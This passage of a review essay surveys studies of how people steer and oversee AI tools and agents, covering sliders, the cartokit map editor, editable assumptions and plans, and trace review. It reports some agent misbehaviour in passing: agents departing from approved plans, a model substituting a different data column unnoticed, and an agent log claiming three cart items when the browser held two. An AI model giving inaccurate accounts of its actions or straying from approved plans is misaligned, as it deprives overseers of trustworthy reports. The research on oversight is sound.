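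Sixteen people revised five short texts with DimSteer's sliders and the same five by prompting. The sliders took less effort (a median rating of 2 out of 7, compared with 6 for prompting) and less time (about three minutes per text, compared with nearly six). But people rated their success the same with both, at 6 out of 7. Nine said the sliders gave them more control, while seven chose prompting, and half would rather use the sliders for their own writing. Some missed being able to explain what they wanted, because Mallavarapu and Gu had asked them to rely on the sliders in the DimSteer part of the study.

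Participants thought the labels were fairly accurate, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described (the median was 4.5, not reliably above the neutral midpoint of 4). Thirteen of the sixteen used the view that marked changes, and nine kept it open throughout the slider tasks, so most people didn't rely on the labels alone.

All sixteen participants said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but fifteen said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. In some cases, a slider clearly gave people a word for something they already had in mind. One had said beforehand that a message needed "more seriousness", and recognised "Formality" as what they meant. Another wanted the storm to feel more uncomfortable, had no idea how to describe that, and was pleased to find "Dissonance". In other cases,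 people may have liked a change mainly because the slider offered it. Asking them to choose between the drafts later, without the labels, would help to tell these cases apart.

Sliders may not need to come from the model's activations. Mallavarapu and Gu showed eight other people two lists of labels for each of four prompts, one from DimSteer and one that GPT-5.6 had made up. They judged 81% of DimSteer's labels and 84% of GPT-5.6's to be useful, and found more of DimSteer's unexpected (29% compared with 17%). But they saw only the labels, so the comparison didn't test whether either set of sliders would do what its labels described.

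## The cartokit study: editing by hand and by prompt in one tool

cartokit is an open-source web tool for making interactive maps. Like most controls in ordinary software, its controls have fixed effects that a programmer has defined, whereas the effect of a slider labelled "professional" depends on how a language model interprets the word in each new text. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), Ziegler, Cao and colleagues at Berkeley added a prompt box to cartokit so that people could make the same changes by clicking or by typing, and then observed which they chose.

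### A map as a list of edits

Interactive maps on news sites are usually programs written in JavaScript. With cartokit, people edit the map itself and the tool writes the program. Suppose a journalist has loaded election results and wants a choropleth map, in which each precinct is shaded by how it voted. She picks "Choropleth" from a menu. Her click produces a structured edit, a short record of which part of the map to change, which property, and the new value. One part of cartokit then updates the program, and another updates the map on her screen.

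Any map program is then a starting program plus a list of edits:

`e = (δ_n ∘ … ∘ δ_1) e_0`

Here `e_0` is the starting program, each δ (delta) is one edit, and the circles mean that the edits apply one after another, beginning with `δ_1`. The formula is the same wherever an edit comes from, so a language model can also supply edits if it writes them in the same form. Adding support for this took 780 lines of code in a tool that already had about 13,000.

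The model in cartokit can only choose edits from a fixed set. Coding assistants, by contrast, normally write program text, so they can change anything, including parts the person was happy with.

### From a prompt to four edits

In Ziegler and colleagues' example, someone asks for the Democratic vote share by precinct in "a political color scheme". The model, GPT-5, might turn this into four edits:

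1. Make the layer a choropleth.
2. Colour the precincts by the data column `pct_dem_lead`.
3. Sort the values into bands by the "Equal Interval" method, which makes every band equally wide.
4. Use a colour scheme that runs from red to blue.

GPT-5 writes these edits token by token, under a restriction called constrained decoding. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the version that cartokit uses. The developer supplies a schema, a description of every form the output may take. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. (Malleable Prompting's sliders only make tokens more or less likely.)

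The schema for a colour in cartokit requires a # followed by exactly six characters, each a digit or a letter from A to F. After `#1F4`, GPT-5 can continue with 9 or E but not with G, however probable G was. Column names must likewise exist in the data, so the model can't misspell or invent one.

The tool then applies the four edits as if someone had made them by clicking. The map, the menus and the program text all update. The edits go into the ordinary history, where the journalist can undo them one at a time. The colour change came last, so if she dislikes only that, she can undo it and keep the other three edits.

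GPT-5 can also return an edit called `unknown` when it can't express the request. An option like this is necessary because, as OpenAI's current developer guide *Structured Outputs* warns, a model will try to fit the schema even when the request is unrelated to it, and may invent values as a result.

### Valid edits and intended edits

This design guarantees that every edit is valid and that the map always matches the program, so neither clicks nor prompts can leave someone with a broken program and a blank screen. In *Fast Direct Manipulation Programming with Patch-Reconciliation Correspondence*, Ziegler, Lubin and Chasins (2025) proved the second guarantee for an earlier version: changing the map directly gives the same result as running the edited program from the beginning. Changing the map directly is also faster, with a median delay about a third as long.

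Neither guarantee ensures that an edit is the one the person meant. In the example, she asked for vote share, but `pct_dem_lead`, judging by its name, is the Democrats' lead over their opponents. A candidate who wins 48% to 46% has a share of 48% and a lead of 2 points. The column may be the closest match in the data, and she might be happy with it, but a schema can't check that. She also didn't mention equal bands.

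One participant in the experiment asked for a layer coloured by `pct_dem_lead`, using the column's exact name, but GPT-5 coloured it by `votes_total`. Both columns existed, so the edit was valid. The map looked plausible, and the participant didn't notice the error.

Other research finds the same gap between valid and correct output, mostly in small models. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five models matched the required schema 78.6% to 92.9% of the time without constraints and 100% with them. Even with constraints, they failed to carry out some instructions, for instance by leaving out an action. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema".

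According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), constraints often reduce correctness on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, because the model has to reason inside the format. The paper's remedy is to let the model draft freely, then convert the draft to the required format. The loss of correctness is probably minor for a large model writing four short edits.

Even so, a prompt in cartokit is easier to check than a saved brush or button whose words a model reinterprets each time. GPT-5 interprets a cartokit prompt once and turns it into ordinary settings, which the journalist can read in the menus and which will keep working the same way. The menus also don't rely on GPT-5's report of what it did, so GPT-5 can't make a menu show one column while the map uses another.

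The drawback is that somebody has to define every edit beforehand. This is feasible for maps because map-makers already agree on what a colour scheme or a band is. It would be much harder for prose, since nobody can write down exactly what "more formal" should do to a sentence.

### Eighteen people and three tools

Twelve of the 18 participants were professional data journalists, and the rest were students and researchers. Half the participants were experts in JavaScript and half were near-novices, though many of the latter were expert map-makers. Each person used three setups, in varying order: cartokit with only its controls, cartokit with controls and prompts, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot through its web chat with GPT-5.

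With each tool, participants had 30 minutes to reproduce a map from *The Washington Post*, given a picture of it, the data and brief instructions. They then had ten minutes to make any map they liked from other data. After each task they rated their workload on six scales from 0 to 20, where lower is better.

| | Controls only | Controls and prompts | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the map | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
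| Median time | 5m 17s | 7m 11s | over 30m |
| Workload, reproducing a map | 4.33 | 4.86 | 10.02 |
| Workload, exploring data | 4.88 | 4.95 | 10.51 |

Six of the nine people who failed with Copilot gave up before their time ran out. The gap between Copilot and either version of cartokit is far too large to be due to chance. Adding prompts to cartokit made no clear difference. The median within-person slowdown was 4 minutes 23 seconds, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about two minutes faster to seven and a half minutes slower.

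Completion in this study measures steering more than oversight. Participants said when they thought they had finished, and the researcher then checked the map against a list of criteria the participants hadn't seen. If something was missing, the researcher asked them to add it. A completed map therefore doesn't show that the participant had noticed what was missing, and Ziegler and colleagues don't report how many of these reminders the researcher gave.

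When people had both controls and prompts, only 181 of their 2,946 edits (6.14%) came from prompts. Those edits came from 55 prompts, about three edits per prompt. If every other edit took one action by hand, prompts made up about 2% of their actions. Fourteen of the 18 participants started by hand, and some never typed a prompt during a task.

### Why the controls helped

Participants had to think of what to ask Copilot for, whereas in cartokit they could look through the controls and recognise what they needed. Fourteen of them went down the panel more or less in order, starting with the type of map and finishing with details such as colours and symbol sizes. The panel in effect divided the task into steps for them, and dividing a task this way is a large part of writing a good prompt.

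Those steps were also small. Each click changed one thing, and people could see its effect on the map and the code. With Copilot, participants often asked for a whole map at once, and one bad prompt could undo earlier progress. One expert had both datasets showing correctly, then asked Copilot to set the size and colour of the squares. The new program ran out of memory. The expert tried a simpler request to get back to a working map, but got a legend with no map. "I felt like I had no control of what was going on", the expert said afterwards.

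Another participant had a map of power plants with symbols sized by capacity and asked Copilot to colour them by category. Copilot added the colours but removed the sizing. A structured edit to the colours would have kept the sizing.

More than half of the participants at some point got a program from Copilot that displayed nothing. Near-novices could then do little except report that it didn't work. The amount of code was also a problem. One near-novice said "I'm scared" after receiving a file of 403 lines.

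Using cartokit also changed how people wrote prompts for Copilot. Ten participants who had already used cartokit organised their Copilot prompts around its categories. One asked for a choropleth map, named the column, chose red and requested five bands, in nearly the same order as cartokit's controls. Ziegler and colleagues think prompting this way helped, and point out that three of the four near-novices who succeeded with Copilot had used cartokit first. But each order of the three tools was equally common, so two-thirds of all participants had used cartokit before Copilot, and three out of four is about what chance would produce. The prompts became more precise, but the study doesn't establish that they worked better.

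In the combined tool, participants also used the controls to guess what the model could do. One avoided asking for complicated spatial analysis because the panel had no tools for it, and explained, "I was constrained by what I knew I could do without the chatbot." Guessing this way spared participants some prompts that would have failed. Hutchins and colleagues had expected in 1985 that people would fit their requests to the interface like this.

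### Specialised controls against a general assistant

The comparison with Copilot has a serious confound. Cartokit is designed for this kind of map, whereas Copilot is for programs of any kind. The results therefore can't separate the effect of clicking rather than typing from the effect of using a specialised tool rather than a general one. A version of cartokit with only the prompt box would have separated the two, but the study didn't include one.

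The participants' backgrounds may also have biased the results in cartokit's favour. All 18 had used mapping or drawing software, but only 11 had used a language model for programming. Experience with such models didn't predict success with Copilot, though 18 people are too few to rule out a connection.

The Copilot result is also out of date. The sessions began in August 2025, and participants had to copy code into a separate editor to run it. In July 2026, the researchers gave the same three tasks to Claude Code, an agent that can run its own programs and look at the results, using Opus 4.8. It completed two of them from the written description alone. Each task took between 6 minutes 36 seconds and 20 minutes 36 seconds, not counting the time to write the description.

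On the remaining map, the agent's browser couldn't display the data properly, so its screenshots were little use for checking its edits. The agent styled one layer wrongly and transformed the data in another incorrectly. Ziegler, who knew the data and the task, spotted both errors and had the agent fix them with two prompts. The 50% completion rate is therefore a poor guide to what people could now do with words alone, although someone still had to recognise that the map was wrong.

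*Plottery* (Hempel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. Plottery adds menus, sliders and dragging to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. As in cartokit, every manual action changes the code. Ten people, nearly all graduate students in technical subjects, tried to reproduce charts with a limit of ten minutes each. All ten succeeded with AI and code but no graphical controls, while only three succeeded with the controls and code but no AI.

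The difference probably comes from what the controls offered. The menus in cartokit list things map-makers already think about, such as colour schemes and types of map, while Plottery's menus list Matplotlib's many functions and settings. Plottery's participants could see what they might change but often couldn't tell which change would produce the chart they wanted. One task also required turning a list of successes and failures into a list of colours, and Plottery had no control for that. In the 1985 terminology, dragging and clicking kept the articulatory distance short in both tools, but only cartokit also kept the semantic distance short.

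The choices people made within the combined version of cartokit are better evidence about clicking and typing, since both led to the same edits. But limiting prompts to the same edits also removed one of the main advantages of language, that people can ask for things no menu offers. GPT-5 was slow and sometimes timed out, and ten participants gave up on prompting after it failed, some after a single failure. The 6.14% therefore reflects how useful prompts were in this tool with this model. People would probably have typed more with a faster and more reliable model.

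### When people chose words

Participants mostly used language for jobs that were tedious by hand. Setting the boundaries between colour bands by hand took six to nine separate entries. One participant instead described the whole set in one request, asking for boundaries at every ten percentage points away from zero. Others spent a long time styling one layer, then asked GPT-5 to style a second layer to match, allowing for differences in the data. Hutchins and colleagues had listed both repeating actions and referring to whole classes of objects as drawbacks of direct manipulation. In cartokit, people could do a job once by hand and then ask for it again in a sentence, without writing a script.

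A few people typed prompts because they were stuck. One near-novice wanted to colour power plants by energy source, but the menu didn't list that column. The layer was set up for numbers, so cartokit had hidden every column that contained words. GPT-5 found the three edits needed. Others tried ambitious requests that they assumed the controls couldn't handle, such as combining two layers by location, mostly to find out what the model could do.

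However, participants who got stuck didn't always write a prompt. The one who had the most trouble with the controls never typed a prompt while reproducing the map, and said they didn't know whether it had to use technical terms. Technical terms did matter for two participants in the Plottery study, who repeatedly described how a colour scale should look without getting the result they wanted, because they didn't use Matplotlib's terms.

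Participants who typed a request also had to check what the model had done, and they weighed that effort against the work the model saved them. One participant asked GPT-5 to match the style of two layers. It missed three settings, including the opacity, and the participant noticed something was off and corrected them by hand. Another asked for bands in steps of 0.25, saw in the panel that the method had changed to "Equal Interval", and guessed that the word "increment" had caused it. Participants found the panel quicker to check than the code, and the map alone often didn't show everything that had changed. But the panel only helped people who looked at it and knew what it should show, and nobody counted how many wrong edits went unnoticed.

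People using other tools divide the work differently. In Hempel and colleagues' study, participants could use all the tool's features in their last task, and eight of the ten made their first real progress with AI. Participants liked the graphical controls for visual adjustments such as moving a legend, and edited the code directly for small changes. *ShapeTalk* (2026) lets people search for patterns in data over time by typing, choosing features from a list or sketching the shape. In one of its tasks, 84% of the 13 participants began by typing or choosing features. A shape such as "a sharp rise and then a slow fall" is easy to describe without drawing it.

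The choice also depends on the person. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students did 16 small tasks in a website management system, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group had only the graphical interface, another also had an AI assistant, and a third had both but was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The third group averaged 5.71 clicks per task, compared with 9.99 for the group without an assistant, but time per task did not differ significantly. Individual differences accounted for about half of the variation in how much people used the assistant, and some of those told to rely on it hardly used it.

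Dizon and colleagues expected people to avoid the assistant when a mistake would do more damage, but found no sign of this. Participants sent it an average of 0.39 messages for each deletion and 0.25 for each update, and the differences between kinds of task could be due to chance. Message counts don't show whether people worded their requests more carefully or checked the results more closely for deletions. But designers can't assume that people will switch to the controls when the stakes are higher, so Dizon and colleagues recommend previews, confirmation steps and undo for the assistant's actions, at least as strong as those for actions by hand.

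## Editable assumptions and plans: two studies of correcting an AI before it acts

The previews that Dizon and colleagues recommend come just before an action. A model can also list its assumptions about a request and its plan for carrying it out earlier, for the person to edit. If someone asks for last year's sales and the model has assumed that the year ends in December, she can change it to April before the model calculates anything. Correcting an assumption is a form of steering, but it depends on oversight, because she first has to notice that the assumption is wrong. Two experiments tested how well people notice and correct such mistakes. In one, experienced data analysts used a model that always made mistakes. In the other, members of the public worked with plans for everyday tasks, half of which were correct.

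### The Nivea question

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) begins with a study of 15 people who analysed data using ChatGPT and a plugin that ran its code. Participants wrote 301 prompts, 36 of which corrected an assumption ChatGPT had made. They often had to work out these mistakes from the code, which averaged 24 lines per response. They also lost track of long conversations and asked for an undo button.

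The researchers then built two tools that list the model's assumptions separately from its code. Both used GPT-4 Turbo, which is much weaker than current models. One test task, using a file of grocery products, was "Show me the top five highly rated products by Nivea". GPT-4 Turbo didn't recognise that Nivea has several sub-brands, and it didn't clean up the rating column to extract the numbers accurately. Either mistake can still produce a plausible list of five products.

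The first tool, Phasewise, shows all the assumptions at the start. It picks out columns that seem relevant, such as brand and rating, and lists the assumptions under each, along with what the model will do based on them. Under "brand", it might list the assumption that Nivea products have the brand name "Nivea", so the model will keep only rows with that exact name. The analyst can change this to include every brand name that contains "Nivea". She can also open a summary of the rating column, see that some entries aren't plain numbers, and add an instruction to deal with them. Phasewise then shows her a plan in ordinary language, which she can also edit before it produces the code and the answer.

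Stepwise, the other tool, divides the task into small goals, such as selecting the Nivea products. The analyst checks the assumptions for each goal, runs the code and can look through the resulting table before the tool proposes the next goal. A missing sub-brand should be easier to notice in a table of all Nivea products than in a final list of five. But she can't see the later goals, so she doesn't know whether the model will clean up the ratings. Several participants disliked not knowing what came next.

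Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared both tools with a chat version that also listed assumptions but didn't let people edit them. The model then immediately wrote and ran the code, and people had to ask for changes in a follow-up message.

In all three versions, people can easily check an assumption only if it is on the list. A model that hasn't accounted for sub-brands may list nothing about them, leaving the analyst to think of them herself. Current agents can leave similar gaps. In an interview for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a software developer described a plan that relied on a component the network didn't allow. The plan didn't mention the restriction, which was documented deep in another team's wiki.

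### More control, similar mistakes

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each tool and two with chat, for a total of 108 task episodes. The researchers had altered the tasks and data until the model failed every time in ten test runs per version. Participants therefore always had something to correct, and they knew that was their job. When they said they had finished, the researcher checked the answer and gave a hint if a mistake remained.

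Participants felt significantly more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise than with chat. They also found it easier to step in when something went wrong and to verify the results. One participant said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it". However, participants didn't rate either tool as significantly easier to steer than chat, and didn't feel more successful with them. They found the amount of information in Phasewise more overwhelming.

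The difference in missed mistakes was much less clear. In 31 of the 108 episodes, participants declared success while an error remained. They needed 13 hints with chat, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .606). With only 18 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Completion times didn't differ significantly either.

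Participants eventually finished 101 of the 108 tasks, sometimes with hints from the researcher. Without the hints, they would have accepted a wrong answer in more than a quarter of the episodes. The participants were experienced analysts who expected errors, so people who assume the model is right would probably miss more.

It is also unclear how much the editable assumptions contributed to the feeling of control. Unlike the chat version, Phasewise and Stepwise let people edit the code, ask questions about a selected part of it, and query the data in a side panel. Participants queried the data this way 82 times, mostly to understand what it contained. In a task about Korean dramas, one participant found genres recorded as "Unknown" in Phasewise's summary of the genre column and immediately changed the assumption. The tool was meant to work this way, but the participant found the error by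 looking at the data, and the list of assumptions was then a convenient place to correct it.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe the gain as perceived control and write that "actual control should be measured in future work".

### Why people avoided some edits

People sometimes lost work when they changed an assumption. Both tools generated each part of the analysis from the parts above it, so when someone changed an early assumption, the tool regenerated everything below it and discarded any edits there.

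Suppose the analyst has fixed the ratings by editing the code, and then notices that a sub-brand is missing. It is safer to correct the brand filter in the code as well, although the brand assumption near the top is the obvious place to fix this. Changing the assumption would make the model write new code, and she would lose her repair to the ratings. She would also have to read all the new code, because the model may have changed something else.

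Participants avoided edits for these reasons. One was surprised that the tool "forgot" an earlier change, and another didn't want to "read everything every time" they made a small one. The tools kept the old version in a separate tab, but the new version didn't include the lost edits. Editing an assumption therefore restarted the analysis from that point, although it looked like one of Shneiderman's small, reversible steps. In cartokit, by contrast, a person can change a map's colours without losing the bands they have set.

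Editing the code had a different drawback, because it did not update the assumptions above it. After the analyst's repair, the code included the sub-brands, but the list could still contain the assumption that only the brand "Nivea" counts, which would mislead a colleague who read only the assumptions. The code GPT-4 Turbo wrote also sometimes did not appear to reflect an edited assumption. So, unlike cartokit's menus, the list was not a reliable record of what the program did.

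Some participants preferred to see an answer before correcting anything. One expected errors in the code even when the plan looked reasonable. Waiting for the answer makes sense for a question about skin cream, but a bank transfer is hard to undo, and Terry and colleagues would have people check such actions first.

### Editing an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used six everyday tasks, including bank transactions. The researchers recruited participants online and analysed results from 248 of them. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time, and acted only in a simulation, so no real money was at risk.

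For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as buying a currency. Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could supervise the execution by approving each action, giving feedback on it or choosing a different one. The study had four groups of 60 to 64 people, who could only edit the plan, only supervise the execution, do both or do neither.

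The table gives the share of tasks in each group that ended with a correct result.

| Task | Original plan | Neither | Supervise only | Edit plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Puts both trades in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Omits finding the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Has an unnecessary last step | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
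| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped most clearly with the currency trades. The request was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both under one main step. Since the agent could take only one action per main step, it bought the euros and then stopped. Splitting the step would have solved this, and a tutorial had explained the format. Only about 10% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result, but that was still a significant improvement, since nobody got one without editing.

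Editing the plan made the results worse for the alarms. The original plan was correct, and the agent nearly always carried it out properly when left alone. The success rate fell to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not supervise its execution. Plan editing also significantly lowered the quality of the plans for the flights, the trip and the TV repair, which the researchers scored from 1 to 5.

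He and colleagues don't say which edits caused the damage. Participants used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. Deleting a step also removed all the details beneath it. Some participants found the plans too detailed, so they may have deleted information that the agent needed.

Supervising execution helped with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. People who could change that choice succeeded in 22% or 23% of cases, compared with 3% or 6% for those who couldn't. Reading the plan beforehand could not have revealed this mistake, because the agent hadn't made it yet. More generally, the agent still got 235 cases wrong out of 717 where the plan had the top score, usually because it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

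Averaged over all six tasks, the four groups didn't differ significantly in how often they got a correct result. But that average combines improvements on some tasks with declines on others. A study that used only flawed plans would have missed the declines, as would one like Kazemitabaar and colleagues', where the model was always wrong.

In a pilot study, nine people rated the currency, credit card and repair tasks as riskier than the other three. Those were also the tasks with flawed plans, so the experiment can't show whether people check a plan more carefully when more is at stake.

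### Why people trusted flawed plans

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted a plan with a lower one. About half of the judgements were calibrated in every group, whether or not people could edit the plans. Among participants who could not edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan.

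He et al. think the plans were misleading because they looked plausible. The plans had a clear numbered structure and covered most of what the person had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice", and saw nothing to improve.

The currency plan shows why reading for sense wasn't enough. Its steps were to buy the euros, confirm the purchase, sell the dollars and confirm the sale. These would be complete instructions for a human assistant, but the problem lay in how the agent would turn them into actions, which the plan didn't show. He and colleagues suggest displaying the predicted action beside each step while people edit. People editing the currency plan would then have seen a single action beside a step that needed two.

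That flaw also comes from this agent's format. A current agent would probably make both trades from the same plan, so the 0% success rate is weak evidence about today's agents. The more lasting finding is that people approved a plan without knowing how the agent would interpret it.

The measure of calibrated trust also has a weakness, because the researchers asked people about the outcome but compared their answers with the score for the plan. The credit card plan had a flaw, so trusting it counted as a mistake, even though 78% of its fully automatic runs succeeded. Trusting the plan for the trip to Japan counted as correct, although only 6% of its fully automatic runs succeeded. The figures therefore show that people rarely recognised a flawed plan, but not how well they predicted success.

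A second question, about the execution, avoids this problem because the researchers compared the answers with the actual results. People judged correctly about 65% of the time in every group, so taking part in the execution didn't make them noticeably better at telling a correct result from a wrong one.

Plan editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people were less confident about the stages they had taken part in. Their lower confidence didn't make them better at telling wrong results from right ones. The drop in confidence doesn't contradict the greater sense of control that Kazemitabaar and colleagues found. He and colleagues didn't ask participants how much in control they felt, and people can feel in control of a plan while doubting that their changes were right.

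Studies therefore need to measure separately whether people feel in control, whether they actually correct the plan, and whether they trust it appropriately. Someone can feel in control simply because she can change the plan, but to correct it she has to know what to change, and to trust it appropriately she has to know whether anything is still wrong. People could have fixed the currency plan with the button for splitting a step, but most didn't see that it needed fixing.

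### Studies with newer models

The closest successor to Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment is the summative study in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, which used Gemini 3.0 Flash. The tool lets people edit a list of requirements before the agent starts, then pauses after each important change to the spreadsheet. If someone edits a step that later steps depend on, the tool regenerates the later steps in a new branch and shows the old and new branches as a tree. Fifteen of the 16 participants used the branches, so showing both versions may reduce the fear of losing work.

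Participants again felt more in control than with an ordinary agent, but completed about the same share of the requirements (53% compared with 50%). Sessions with the tool revealed an average of 2.12 problems, compared with 1.75 with the ordinary agent, but that count includes problems the tool pointed out, and the paper reports no significant difference. It concludes that people caught errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet, but the evidence is mainly participants' own comments. The step-by-step tool may also make people check less carefully. One participant trusted it more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking it.

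Programmers face the same problem with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can write a plan for approval before they change any code. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who used such agents. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or moved quickly through the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often expected to check the code later or knew they could undo the changes. One said repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

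Waypoint, the tool they built in response, lets developers challenge individual assumptions, edit parts of the plan and add criteria for judging the finished work. Sixteen developers compared it with the agents' own planning modes. With Waypoint, they made more comments about what the software should do and how to verify it, and felt more in control. They also spent longer on the review, which is encouraging if they would otherwise have approved the plan with little thought. But they felt more ready to accept the agent's plans, which is an improvement only if the plans were better or the developers had become better at judging them.

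Approving a good plan may also make people too confident in the work that follows. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) planned with agents partly because agents working alone often filled gaps in the instructions wrongly. According to Felder and colleagues, some developers then assumed that the agent would follow the plan and reviewed its code less. Felder and colleagues also cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which frequently departed from the plans they were given.

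The evidence is mixed on whether asking people to look for hidden assumptions helps. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final judgement, one group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the model had assumed. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

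People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that exercise. But the difference was statistically reliable only compared with the "what if" group, not the control group. In a model that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, people who looked for assumptions gave significantly less accurate feedback than the control group. Because the two analyses conflict, it isn't clear that the exercise helps. Participants found the "what if" exercise more helpful, although people who did it accepted flawed work most often.

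A study with a much stronger model suggests which errors people are likely to miss. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, working with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data didn't record who had left, so the agent had to invent a substitute. By default, it constructed the substitute from certain columns and then used the same columns to predict it. This produces accuracy of 90% or more, but that accuracy doesn't show whether the model can predict who will leave.

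Fifteen participants ended up with a working model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 participants noticed it, including four with relevant expertise. Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results, but their results were no better than other people's.

Participants then reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI. More than half of them caught most of the errors stated in the text, such as a decision to leave out people who hadn't adopted a tool. Almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the evidence. The study was small, and Ma and colleagues chose a task that they knew would produce the hidden flaw, but the result is still a reason to keep working on editable assumptions. If the agent had listed the columns behind its substitute next to the columns it used for prediction, the flaw would have been visible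 in the text, and experts, at least, might have noticed it.

Once somebody has found an error, editing the plan can work well. In *Plover*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agent failed to complete 26 of 38 difficult tasks. They then repeated those 26 with an expert who could edit the plan, give instructions or mark the relevant place on a screenshot. Results improved on 23 tasks, including 17 that succeeded completely, with about two interventions per task. Plover revises only the remaining steps and keeps completed work, so a correction doesn't have the drawback that Kazemitabaar and colleagues' participants tried to avoid. However, some of the tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and the experts were working on tasks already known to have failed, whereas ordinary users would have to discover the failures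 themselves.

A plan can also change what an agent does first without changing how the task ends. In *The Default Trap* (2026), giving one model a plan on retail tasks reliably changed which information it looked for first. Its success rate was 80.0% without a plan, 77.8% with one plan and 75.6% with another. These plans set priorities and didn't correct mistakes, so the result is compatible with Plover's. But seeing an agent follow the first line of a plan isn't enough to conclude that the rest will go well.

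None of these newer studies repeats He and colleagues' four-group comparison, so we don't know whether people still damage good plans when they work with a stronger agent. They may have more chances to do so, since a better model will presumably write more plans that are best left unchanged.

People may want to approve an action even when there is no error to correct. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, 2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent for five everyday tasks. They most wanted to approve an email, which other people would see and which they couldn't take back. They felt less need to approve a task that had higher stakes but whose result they could check. When the agent acted without showing them a preview, they tended to regret delegating the task even if they rated the result as successful. A preview would have given these students the chance to approve the action, but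 their regret isn't evidence that they would have caught a mistake in it.

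## A requirements checklist for reviewing an agent's work

People often do something else while an agent works, so their first chance to catch a mistake comes when they return to the finished task. Most agents leave a trace, a record of their steps, reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using a trace, and whether a checklist of requirements and assumptions helps. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

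The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft that works in a web browser. Its trace includes the plan, a description of every action, a summary of each group of actions and screenshots. People can edit the plan beforehand or take over the browser, but the second and third studies dealt only with reviewing finished work.

### What the aquarium request left open

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned four visits in a year.

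The request leaves several choices open, even though it looks like simple arithmetic. The aquarium has separate prices for Washington residents, and its prices change from day to day, but the request doesn't give the family's home state or the dates of their visits. It also doesn't say what to do if the agent can't find the youth price, which happened often.

Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but still didn't get the correct answer. Three participants noticed that prices varied by day. One wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.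 Both asked for resident prices, but the agent didn't provide them.

Some participants found a problem that the agent couldn't fix, so not every wrong answer was a failure of review. The scoring was also generous, because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. A family from Seattle could have received a "correct" answer based on prices for visitors from other states.

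The agent's assumption about residency seems to have depended on each website's layout. The aquarium's site requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently assumed the family were not residents. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed they were residents. A current agent would probably find the youth price more often, but it still couldn't determine where the family lives unless someone told it.

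The trace usually contains some sign of these choices, but nine of the twelve participants found it too long, repetitive or hard to relate to anything meaningful. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured this problem in 96 runs by other web agents. The average run had about 12 steps, and only a quarter of them contained anything a person would need in order to check the answer.

A trace can also be false. One participant in the first study added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

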